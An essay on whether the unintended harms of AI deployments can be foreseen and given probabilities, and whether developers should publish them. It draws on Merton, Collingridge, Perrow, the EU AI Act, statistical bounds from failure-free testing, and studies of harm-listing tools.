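# Can the unintended consequences of AI deployment be anticipated, and should their probabilities be made public?

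## What it means to foresee a harm and give it a probability

The unintended consequences of an AI deployment are effects that the system's developers were not trying to produce. Some are beneficial. The harmful ones include a driverless car hitting a cyclist and a chatbot encouraging a user's suicidal thoughts. Developers know about some of these effects before release and learn of others afterwards, at the same time as the public.

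*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review written with experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. Some of these risks have already led to documented harms, while others are uncertain but could be severe. Governments therefore face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench rules that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people unprotected. A probability for each harm would ease the dilemma, but whether anyone can supply one depends on what it takes to foresee a harm and on what exactly the probability refers to.

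### Unintended and unanticipated consequences

The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the subject its modern form in a 1936 paper, "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". "Unanticipated" and "unintended" mean different things, but they came to look like synonyms because later writers, and Merton himself, often used "unintended" where the paper had "unanticipated". A company that sells aspirin does not want its customers to bleed, but it knows that the drug thins the blood and that some of them will, so the bleeding is unintended but anticipated. A consequence is unanticipated only if nobody responsible for the release foresaw it.

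The difference matters for disclosure because a developer cannot publish a probability for a harm that no one has thought of. But a developer that foresaw a harm and released the system anyway has accepted a risk on other people's behalf in exchange for some benefit, and those people may reasonably want to know what the risk and the benefit are.

Unintended consequences also include misuse, because a system's maker may not intend the harm even when its user does, as when a fraudster writes scam messages with a chatbot. Article 3 of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. The law therefore already covers effects that a maker did not want but should have expected.

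Merton listed five reasons why foresight fails. The first is ignorance. The second is error, where people misread the facts they have, often by assuming that what worked last time will work again. The third is immediate interest, where someone wants the first result of an action so badly that they do not consider the later ones. The fourth is basic values, where people feel bound to act whatever the consequences and so have little reason to think about them. The fifth is the self-defeating prediction, which fails because people hear it and act on it. Merton's example was Marx's forecast of growing misery among workers, which helped spur them to organise and so slowed the trend he had predicted.

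More research is an obvious remedy for ignorance and a poor one for immediate interest, which is the better description of a company hurrying to release a model before its rival does. The self-defeating prediction creates a peculiar difficulty for anyone who wants to check forecasts of AI harm. If a developer announces a 30% chance of some failure and then repairs the fault because of the announcement, the failure never happens and the forecast looks alarmist. (There are also theoretical limits on foresight, which would remain even for a careful and disinterested developer.)

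### From misbehaviour to harm to social effect

Suppose an employer buys a tool that scores résumés, and it gives low marks to anyone with a gap in their work history, although neither the employer nor the developer asked for that. This is misbehaviour, which means the model does something its developer did not want. It harms nobody if the recruiter ignores the scores and reads every application. Harm begins when an applicant who would have got an interview does not get one. If most employers in a city buy the same tool, they will reject the same people, and parents returning to work or people who have been ill will begin to disappear from whole occupations. This is a wider social effect, and it can't be detected by looking at a single rejection.

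*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) separates P(F), the probability of a failure, from P(H|F,A), the probability that the failure leads to harm at a given degree of automation. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly marks down 2% of applications. If recruiters still read every application, 5% of those applicants might miss out on an interview because of the low mark, so the tool would harm 0.1% of all applicants. If software automatically rejects low scorers, 50% might miss out, and the tool would harm 1% of all applicants, ten times as many with the same failure rate.

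A test of the model alone cannot yield a probability of harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about capability tests, arguing that their scores are inputs to a risk estimate but developers too often present them as the estimate itself. Estimating effects on society is even harder. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) gives the example of a résumé-scoring tool, whose effects on society would take substantial resources to trace.

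*Defining AI incidents and related terms*, published by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, uses "AI hazard" for potential harm and "AI incident" for actual harm. A résumé-screening tool that penalises gaps in employment is a hazard until someone is denied an interview because of it, which is an incident.

### What the number can mean

A figure such as "one harm per million conversations" can be an observed frequency, found by counting conversations and harms. It can also be calculated from a model, for example by multiplying 2% by one in twenty, or it can be a judgement of how strongly an informed person expects the harm. People can test all three kinds of figure for calibration by checking whether events given a 10% probability happen about a tenth of the time. For very rare harms, though, this test may need more cases than anyone will ever have.

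Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, rank direct measurement as the best source of estimates, followed by combinations of partial sources and then expert judgement. Where the experts' plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude, the paper recommends giving no estimate and treats that abstention as a finding. The ranking is a sensible default, but a measured frequency describes the past, and the developer may have replaced the model since.

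Whatever its source, a probability must also refer to a clearly defined event. Gasiola and colleagues illustrate this with an old puzzle about weather forecasts. A 40% chance of rain may mean that it rained on 40% of similar days. It may also mean that rain will fall for about 40% of the day, in which case some rain is almost certain and there is more reason to change outdoor plans.

### Why exposure has to be stated

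With AI systems, the same ambiguity can hide a very large number of harms. A probability of harm is counted over some exposure, which could be one conversation, one person's use in a year, or a year of use worldwide. If a chatbot harms someone once in every million conversations, a person who has 1,000 conversations a year runs a risk of about 0.1% a year. If 100 million people use the chatbot that much, they have 100 billion conversations a year, and the expected number of harms is about 100,000.

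Even this assumes the risk is spread evenly across users. If all the harm fell on the most vulnerable 1%, each of them would face a risk of about 10% a year and everyone else would face none. An average over all users would hide the high risk to the people who most needed the warning.

The reverse mistake is to report a count without exposure, such as miles driven. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses driverless cars as its example. American regulators collect crash reports, but a company whose cars drive more miles has more chances to crash, so the count alone is weak evidence of which cars are safer. One study of Waymo's driverless cars did better because it could compare crashes with the 7.14 million miles driven without a human at the wheel. But severe crashes are so rare that it takes hundreds of millions of miles to show a difference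 in safety statistically, and the comparison still has to match road types and driving conditions.

Mengesha and colleagues define exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur". They propose asking how many harms occur among which people, doing what, and in what period, which forces the analyst to state the exposure. They applied this question to American users who raised suicidal thoughts or self-harm with a chatbot, and estimated about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged the user, or failed to discourage them, rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The total therefore rose by two thirds while the rate fell from roughly 60% to 33%, so reporting either change alone would mislead. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot, and their own classifier gave only a 59% weight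 to the conclusion that use had grown while the rate of harm fell. They also counted misbehaviour, in the sense used above, and it is unknown how many of those 4 million conversations ended in injury.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

Some uncertainty comes from randomness in the process itself. A chatbot typically picks its words partly at random, so the same question may get a safe answer one time and a dangerous one the next. Even someone who knew the exact rate of dangerous answers could not say which kind would come next. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing that rate. Touzet and colleagues argue that uncertainty about advanced AI is largely epistemic. There is little historical data, outside researchers often lack access to the models, and developers train these systems by an optimisation process, without a blueprint of how the result works.

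A published figure of "one harm per million conversations" can describe two situations that a regulator ought to treat very differently. In the first, the chatbot's developer has watched billions of conversations and is confident of the rate. Over a year of 100 billion conversations, the chatbot will cause about 100,000 harms, give or take a few hundred if the cases are independent. In the second, the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has a flaw that hurts someone once in 100,000 conversations, and a 90% chance that it has no such flaw. The average is again one in a million, but the year will bring either about a million harms or none.

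People also disagree about how to estimate the probability of a harm that has not happened yet. If 10,000 test conversations produce no harm, a crude frequentist, who equates probability with observed frequency, puts the risk at zero. A Bayesian starts from a prior belief about the rate and updates it; if every rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the estimate is about one in 10,000. A cautious regulator might use the highest rate that the test fails to rule out at the 95% level, about three in 10,000. Over 100 billion conversations, these three estimates from the same data imply no harms, 10 million harms and 30 million harms.

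### How the EU AI Act defines risk

These choices have legal weight in Europe. The AI Act defines risk as the "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity. Touzet and colleagues point out that this wording matches an international standard for product safety. The text of the July 2026 amendment in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changes other definitions in the same article but not this one. The definition doesn't specify a unit of exposure, and according to Gasiola and colleagues, the Commission had not set out any specific method for calculating risk.

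The Act leaves much of the assessment to the companies that build and use the systems, and those companies have reason to prefer a low estimate. A company can get one by calculating the probability of harm per interaction rather than per year, or by collecting little data, observing no harm and reporting a probability of zero. Gasiola and colleagues worry about this practice, which they call "risk hacking".

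The word "combination" is also ambiguous. Its simplest reading is expected risk, which is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its severity, added up over all outcomes. On that reading, a one in 10,000 chance of killing 10,000 people is as bad as one certain death. Many people would disagree, and Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act is also inconsistent with that reading, because it prohibits some uses, such as most live facial recognition by police in public places, without first requiring an estimate of how likely the harm is. They read the Act as giving severity priority over probability. For probability itself, they recommend estimates under several interpretations. This seems right and would take little extra work once the data exist, since a developer that can work out the risk per conversation can usually work out the risk per year.

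### Countable, uncounted and unnamed harms

Probabilities are easier to estimate for some harms than for others. Some can be counted because people have named them and someone can record both the events and the exposure. The clearest case is vehicle crashes, where the exposure is miles driven.

Other harms can be identified, but there is no reliable figure for how often they occur. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children and AI, warns that slow harms such as emotional dependency rarely produce an event that anyone could report, so its figures probably undercount them. Catastrophes that have not occurred, such as an attack with a biological weapon that AI helped to build, cannot be counted at all, so their probability can only come from a model or a judgement.

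Nobody has named the remaining harms, so nobody can give an example of one. At most, one can estimate how often releases bring surprises of any kind, perhaps from past releases, but that estimate doesn't help predict what the next surprise will be.

Publishing data can move a harm from one of these groups to another. Mengesha and colleagues could estimate the frequency of bad responses to suicidal users largely because OpenAI had disclosed, in October 2025, that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Before that, outsiders could identify the harm but had very little data for estimating how often it occurred.

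The first question is how far people can foresee the unintended consequences of releasing an AI system and give them credible probabilities. The second is whether developers should have to make those probabilities public. Answering the first does not settle the second. Even if the probabilities are sound, publishing them carries risks. An estimate of how often a safeguard fails might help an attacker, and readers might take "one in a million" to mean "never". Confidential reports to a regulator might secure most of the benefit without either problem. If the probabilities are not credible, there may still be a case for publishing them, because a range from one in a thousand to one in a billion would at least show the public how little the developer knew.

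## Why some consequences escape foresight: the theoretical arguments

Even a careful developer with no commercial reason to hurry would miss some of the consequences of releasing an AI system. Several theorists have tried to explain why, mostly by studying older technologies such as nuclear power. Most of their arguments support a weaker conclusion than the one often attributed to them, that nobody can foresee the effects of a new technology. For disclosure, it matters whether an argument rules out estimating a probability or only makes the estimate less precise.

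### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a "dilemma of control" in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, society can still change it easily but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, people have arranged their businesses and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. The "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe is a recent version of the same problem.

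In the first month that the résumé-scoring tool is on sale, a regulator could easily require changes to it, but nobody knows yet that marking down gaps in employment will keep parents out of whole occupations. Five years later, employment statistics show the effect, but by then employers have dismissed the recruiters who used to read the applications, so the tool is harder to change.

Collingridge drew mainly on nuclear power, pollution and the car. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, compares the dilemma with the decades of experience since. Regulators did fairly well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, such as a new kind of factory emitting known pollutants. They did worse when the way it caused harm was also new. Industry was already using chlorofluorocarbons on a large scale when Molina and Rowland discovered, in the 1970s, that these chemicals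 could destroy the ozone layer. The article also counts AI among technologies that are especially hard to manage because one name covers many activities with different risks.

On this evidence, the dilemma is less serious for driverless cars hitting cyclists than for people becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots, because engineers and regulators have a century of experience with road crashes and very little with AI companions.

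Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, rather than relying on better prediction. This involves keeping alternatives available, avoiding large fixed costs and choosing designs in which mistakes come to light quickly and do little damage. It can mean building many small power stations instead of a few huge ones, even if the electricity costs more.

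The equivalent for AI is staged release. A developer gives a new model to a small group of users, watches what happens and then admits more, while keeping the old model ready in case it has to switch back. This is practical for a chatbot that runs on the developer's own computers, but much less practical for a model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

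Staged release works well for detecting harms that appear quickly and at small scale. If 10,000 people try a chatbot for a month and it harms one user in 1,000 each month, the developer should expect about ten cases. But a pilot of the résumé tool at three companies would not reveal what happens when most employers in a city use it, since rejected applicants could still find work elsewhere. A month's trial would also miss a dependency that takes years to develop.

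Waiting for better evidence is also a poor policy if the harm could be catastrophic. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, therefore proposes acting now on some risks and deferring others until more evidence emerges about the capabilities that would cause them. The researchers expect that safety research, if it accelerates along with AI development, will reveal the deferred risks before they lead to harm. This is itself a fairly optimistic forecast of how much warning there will be.

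If Collingridge is right, people can still make early estimates, but only imprecise ones. The estimates improve just as acting on them becomes harder.

### Normal accidents

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopaedia article on the theory that came out of the accident, describes four separate failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training, with more than half of the core melting.

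The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents nobody foresees are "normal" in systems with two properties. One is interactive complexity, meaning parts can affect each other in ways neither designers nor operators expect. The other is tight coupling, meaning a failure in one part spreads to others before anyone can intervene. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can find a substitute for an absent teacher. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so sooner or later some small failures will combine in a way nobody anticipated. Such accidents may be rare, but on Perrow's account more effort at prevention will not eliminate them.

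Suppose a hospital uses one AI program to summarise patients' notes and another to draft prescriptions from the summaries. The first program leaves out a penicillin allergy, and the second prescribes penicillin. A third program checks every prescription for allergies, but it reads the same summary, so it misses the error. Each program might have passed its own tests. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives a larger example in which AI controls the water supply that cools the data centres that run AI systems, so one malfunction could have far wider effects.

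Not every AI deployment resembles a reactor, though. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that applying Perrow's theory to a particular deployment requires describing the interactions in it. A chatbot that helps someone plan a holiday is loosely coupled, because the person can ignore its advice. An AI agent that can move money and change software without approval is much closer to the systems that worried Perrow.

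*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) cites Perrow as having shown that catastrophe is a "structural inevitability" in complex, tightly coupled systems. It adds that AI developers have no accumulated operating experience from which to derive safety standards. The lack of experience is a real problem, but the historical record does not support the claim that catastrophe is inevitable. *Accidents, Normal* concedes that the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger were not the kind of accident Perrow described, because people made large and avoidable mistakes. It also says that almost all systems that began as complex and tightly coupled have since become simpler or looser.

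*Social Control of Technological Risks* counts nuclear power and civil aviation as successes. It puts the expected radiation deaths from Three Mile Island at zero. Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident, killed about 35 people soon afterwards and may cause about 4,000 early deaths from cancer, fewer than American coal-fired power stations were causing every year. The article acknowledges that a few decades without a worse disaster may be too short to establish whether these technologies are successes.

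The engineers Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Perrow was too pessimistic because his theory considered only one remedy, redundancy, meaning extra safety devices and backups. They agree that redundancy can backfire. In 1966 a piece of zirconium added to a Michigan reactor as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also remove hazards, simplify designs and loosen the coupling. Air traffic control is safe largely because it divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes. The hospital could make its allergy check read the original notes.

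Some protection does not depend on foreseeing the cause of harm. Dulac and colleagues point out that a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone listing every reason it might sink.

Perrow's argument rules out a complete list of accidents in a complex, tightly coupled system. Designers would also probably have redesigned the system to prevent any failure they foresaw, so the failures that remain tend to be the ones they missed, a selection effect that *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) touches on. But it may still be possible to estimate how often accidents happen without knowing how the next one will unfold. After Bhopal, where a gas leak killed thousands, the American government counted 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly in other circumstances. Nobody could have said which plant would leak next or why, but such releases had happened nearly once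 a year.

### Uncertainty and harms nobody has listed

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in his 1921 book, *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*. With risk, people can work out the probabilities, either because the situation is as simple as rolling a die or because they have records of many similar cases, as a life insurer does. With uncertainty, they may know what could happen but have no such basis for a probability. An AI-assisted biological attack is uncertain in this sense.

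A Bayesian would reply that people who have to make decisions use probabilities whether they admit it or not. Suppose a developer would pay $1 million, but not $10 million, to eliminate the risk of a harm that would cost it $1 billion. If it cares only about average costs, it is acting as though the probability were between 0.1% and 1%. This reply seems right in that Knight's uncertainty doesn't prevent anyone from stating a probability, but it does mean that two sensible people may state very different ones.

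The reply does not work for events that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that such events are the deeper difficulty with advanced AI. When a company tests a new drug, doctors may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how to test for it. AI, however, could cause some harms that nobody has thought of. The paper also warns that people tend to infer future dangers only from past ones.

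They propose lengthening the list by having one group write detailed stories of possible catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. Both groups would repeat the exercise regularly. There is a precedent in American terrorism insurance. In 2024 a government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb had spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta on a Tuesday morning. The scenario specified the street corner, the wind speed and the weight of the explosive.

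Exercises of this kind can identify previously unimagined harms and give them rough probabilities. They cannot show that the list of harms is complete, and Carpenter and colleagues do not claim otherwise. The legal scholar Noam Kolt, in a 2024 article on "algorithmic black swans", writes that "unknown unknowns" are by definition impossible to forecast reliably but that governments can still prepare for them. One of Kolt's suggestions is to use several unrelated kinds of regulation, so that if one fails to prevent a harm, another may.

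This argument does rule out foresight, but only of the particular harm that nobody has named.

### How people adapt to systems and forecasts

People change their behavior in response to an AI system after its developer has tested it. Once applicants learn that a résumé-screening tool marks down gaps in employment, some will describe a year without work as freelance consulting. Even if the developer measured the tool's error rate accurately on last year's résumés, that rate will not apply to this year's. Kolt connects this kind of problem to Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

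People also use models in ways the developer never tested, and competitors react to releases. If one company shortens its safety tests to release a model sooner, its competitors may do the same. Their models would then be more dangerous, and no test of the first company's model could detect that.

But people often adapt in regular ways that researchers can measure. Drivers whose cars need less fuel per mile tend to drive more, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* reports that this can undo up to a third of the fuel savings. A forecast of the savings may be quite good if it includes the extra driving. The behavior of hostile users is harder to forecast, because an attacker will look for whatever the developer's forecast left out.

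Forecasts can change what people do. Merton gave an example of a self-defeating prediction, and Collingridge used the term "hedging circle" for the opposite case, where a prediction helps make itself true. In Genus and Stirling's account, energy planners who fear shortages assume that demand will grow quickly, so they expand supply. Consumers get used to plentiful energy and use more of it, and the high forecast turns out to be right.

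A forecaster who knows how people will react to a forecast can sometimes allow for their reaction. Suppose a fault has a 30% chance of hurting someone if nobody gives a warning, and each percentage point in a published forecast makes users careful enough to reduce this chance by half a point. If the developer publishes 30%, the forecast will be wrong because the true probability will fall to 15%. An accurate forecast would be 20%, since publishing it lowers the probability by ten points, from 30% to 20%.

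In practice, nobody knows the reaction that exactly. It is simpler to make the forecast conditional, such as "30% if we leave the fault in place". This claim still makes sense after the developer repairs the fault, although nobody can then find out whether it was true. Adaptation makes forecasts less precise, harder to score, and useful for less time. It would make forecasting impossible only if people's reactions had no pattern at all.

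### What a test without failures can show

Most of these arguments still allow for estimates, which usually come from testing. Suppose a developer runs 1 million test conversations and finds no failures. If the conversations are independent and each has the same probability *p* of failure, the chance of finding no failures in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which here is 3 per million.

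This is the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, a test of this size would find at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test does not rule out 300,000 failures a year across the 100 billion conversations in the earlier example.

The same formula gives the chance that a test will catch a rare failure. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in a test of 1 million is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 9.5%. The developer would most likely not see the failure and would release the model. Over a year of 100 billion conversations, the failure would then happen about 10,000 times. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the developer would need to test about 30 million conversations.

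These calculations favour the developer because they assume that the test conversations resemble real ones and that someone recognises every failure. If the people or programs that check the answers miss half the failures, the upper bound doubles to 6 per million. A million variations on the same hundred questions would also reveal much less than a million separate conversations. Developers can extrapolate from common failures to rarer ones, but only by assuming that the pattern continues.

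Some industries need much lower failure rates than these. In 1993 the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered programs like those that control aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A typical requirement was a chance of failure of no more than one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. A program that just met this standard would run for about 1.14 million years on average before it failed. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait about 114 years on average for the first failure.

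Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement in reliability. In one experiment, the probability of failure on each input fell from 98% after programmers removed one bug to less than 0.1% after they removed six. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

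The other shortcut is to have three teams write the same program separately and let the majority decide. But people make similar mistakes, so the versions don't fail independently. If they did, and each failed on one input in a million, two or more would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. In an experiment with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

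AI safeguards can also fail together, so a developer who multiplies their failure rates may underestimate the combined risk. Suppose a model wrongly answers one dangerous request in 1,000, and a separate filter misses one dangerous answer in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives one in a million, but a request disguised well enough to get past the model may well get past the filter too. If every request that got past the model also got past the filter, the combined rate would be one in 1,000.

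Chatbots are easier to test than aircraft software in one respect. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that run slowly in real use but quickly in tests. If a system receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, about 16 days of testing could show that it meets their standard. A chatbot's developer can also test faster than real use by running thousands of conversations at once, so testing 30 million of them is expensive but possible. Deciding whether each of the 30 million answers is harmful is harder, and a new model may need a new test.

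Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Testing can support a claim such as "fewer than 3 failures per million conversations", but not "one in a trillion", however carefully the developer tests.

### Kinds of failure that have not appeared yet

The calculations so far treat all failures alike. But a developer may also want to know how likely users are to meet a kind of failure that never appeared in testing. The mathematician I. J. Good published a method for estimating this in 1953 and credited the basic idea to Alan Turing. The estimate is based on the number of kinds of failure that appeared exactly once in testing.

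Suppose that in a test of 1 million conversations, 12 kinds of failure appear exactly once each and others appear more often. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next conversation will show a new kind of failure is 12 in 1 million.

This is because the next conversation is much like any of those in the test. If we took out each test conversation in turn, we would find that exactly 12 of the million show a kind of failure that appears nowhere else in the test. The next conversation should therefore have about a 12 in a million chance of showing a new kind of failure. Over 100 billion conversations, that implies about 1.2 million with kinds of failure missing from the test, though many of these will be repeats of one another.

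This partly answers Carpenter and colleagues, because it puts a probability on failures that nobody has listed. But it works only if future use resembles the sample, and it might not for many reasons. Users might start giving the chatbot access to their bank accounts, or attackers might discover a new trick. The estimate would then be out of date, and nothing in the original test would reveal the change.

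The result also depends on what counts as a kind of failure. If the testers treat wrong advice about each medicine as a separate kind, they will find many kinds that appear only once. If they instead put all bad medical advice in one category, they will find fewer, and the estimate will fall without the chatbot becoming any safer. The estimate also counts a new kind of rudeness the same as a new kind of failure that could kill someone. It covers only failures that a checker could recognise in a single conversation, so it would miss a social effect such as the disappearance of parents from an occupation.

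### When the safety argument is wrong

A developer that wants to claim a very low probability therefore has to rely on more than testing. It might argue, for instance, that a model lacks the knowledge to help with a biological weapon. But the argument might contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability of disaster is really the probability given that the calculation and everything behind it are sound. The overall probability is

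P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed),

where X is the disaster. Suppose the argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a million and is 99% likely to be sound. Suppose also that, if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. The first part of the sum is then about 1 in a million and the second is 10 in a million, for a total of about 11 in a million. More than nine tenths of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

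A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and not every flawed paper is retracted. Mistakes also happen when the stakes are obvious. In 1954 the designers of an American nuclear bomb predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. The explosion reached 15 megatons because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium, and its fallout fatally injured a Japanese fisherman.

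Their main example is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One safety analysis for a collider at Brookhaven put the risk from a hypothetical substance called strange matter below about two in a billion per year. The analysis had around 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the analysis was meant to measure.

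After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety argument. It had treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such disasters are rare, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still less than one in a trillion per year, so the flaw mattered little, but nobody could have known that before it was found. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that another physicist, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of disaster probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, though it is hard to believe that anyone could be so sure of any argument.

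Nobody knows the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, so the formula can't supply a reliable total. In the example above, changing that chance from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 reduces the total from 11 in a million to about 2 in a million, and changing it to one in 100 raises the total to about 101 in a million. But the formula shows that one in a million is too low under all three assumptions, and that the developer has to defend its confidence in the argument as well as the calculation.

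The correction matters much less for common harms. If a developer estimates a 10% chance of some failure and there is a 1% chance that its reasoning is flawed, the overall probability of that failure must lie between 9.9% and 10.9%. The possibility of error mainly limits how small a probability anyone can credibly claim.

Independent arguments can lower that limit. Suppose the developer has a second argument for the same estimate, also with a 1% chance of being flawed. If the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both arguments are flawed is one in 10,000, and the probability of disaster falls from 11 in a million to about 1.1 in a million. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider used two arguments in this way. The first was that any tiny black holes would evaporate at once. The second was that if they did not, and could grow fast enough to threaten the Earth, similar ones made by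 cosmic rays would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

An AI developer might similarly argue that its model knows too little to help design a biological weapon, and that even if the model did know enough, a separate filter would block its answers. The two arguments are independent only if they share no assumptions. If the developer tested both the model and the filter with the same list of dangerous questions, both arguments could fail on a question missing from that list.

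## Studies of people and models asked to list possible harms

One way to look for harms before a release is to ask people to list them. Since 2020, researchers have studied lists of possible AI harms written by scientists, developers, members of the public and language models. In most studies, they counted the harms listed or judged whether they were plausible. In a few recent ones, they compared the lists with records of actual harm, which is a better test of foresight.

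### The NeurIPS impact statements

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its possible effects on society, good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected all 1,898 statements, which averaged 169 words. About 10% of papers in effect opted out, for example by writing "not applicable". The longest statement, at 4,337 words, came with OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3 and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail.

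The statements leaned positive, with an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative". A fifth had no synonym of "negative". The measure is crude, as Ashurst and colleagues admit, because researchers can promise better medical care without using any of the counted words.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) examines the themes in a sample of these statements. Ashurst and colleagues report that the sample had 300 statements, of which 24% mentioned bias, 21% robustness and reliability, 19% privacy and only 6% effects on labour.

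It is hard to tell from these statements how much the scientists could have foreseen. In a survey of NeurIPS authors, just under half said they had spent less than an hour on their statement. The conference set no standard of quality, and scientists gained little by describing serious dangers. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, which asks whether the paper discusses potential negative effects.

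### Tools that prompt for harms

Software can make it easier to think of harms. *BLIP* (2024) presents a catalogue of undesirable consequences of digital technology, which a program extracts from online articles. Computer scientists who used the catalogue considered more consequences, and a wider variety, than when they relied on memory or an ordinary web search. In a second study, six researchers each found several consequences that applied to their own projects, in less than 15 minutes on average.

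*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) reviews several other tools. AHA!, from 2023, uses a language model to write examples of how a planned system could hurt particular groups of people. As a developer builds an application, Farsight retrieves reports of past incidents that resemble the developer's prompt. It then suggests uses, people who might be affected and possible harms, all of which the developer can edit.

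In the evaluation of *Farsight* (2024), 42 participants listed 895 different possible harms. Three people then rated each one for likelihood and severity on a four-point scale. One harm was that an email tool might leak data from other users' messages, and the raters disagreed about how likely this was, scoring it 3, 1 and 2.

RiskLens, the tool that Tang and colleagues built, recommends past incidents that may hold lessons for a new product. It would handle a résumé-scoring tool as follows:

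1. The developer writes a description of the tool. A language model, GPT-4o, then assigns it one value for each of eight features, such as its technology, its industry and its users.
2. The program scores each incident in its collection, which has grown to 2,034, by how closely it matches the tool.
3. It shows the five incidents with the highest scores. One might be a hiring program that discriminated against women.
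4. A language model explains how something similar could happen with the new tool and suggests precautions. The developer can correct the ratings of likelihood, harmfulness and urgency.

The score in the second step is

score = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β_text × *s* + *b*),

where each *m* is 1 if the product and the incident share that feature and 0 if they do not, *s* is the similarity of the two descriptions, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The program learns the weights β and the constant *b* from 50,000 pairs of products and incidents. GPT-4o had rated each pair from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including factual accuracy and relevance to the context.

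A language model used as a judge rated RiskLens's recommendations above those of a simpler method in 86.2% of comparisons, and in 85.3% for products launched after the training data ended. This shows that the tool can find incidents that a language model rates as relevant to new products. But Tang and colleagues did not follow those products to see whether they hurt anyone.

### Scenarios from the public and from language models

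Other researchers ask people to write stories. In *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), Kieslich and colleagues used this method to explore what generative AI might do to the news. They say scenario writing aims to describe plausible futures without trying to predict which one will happen.

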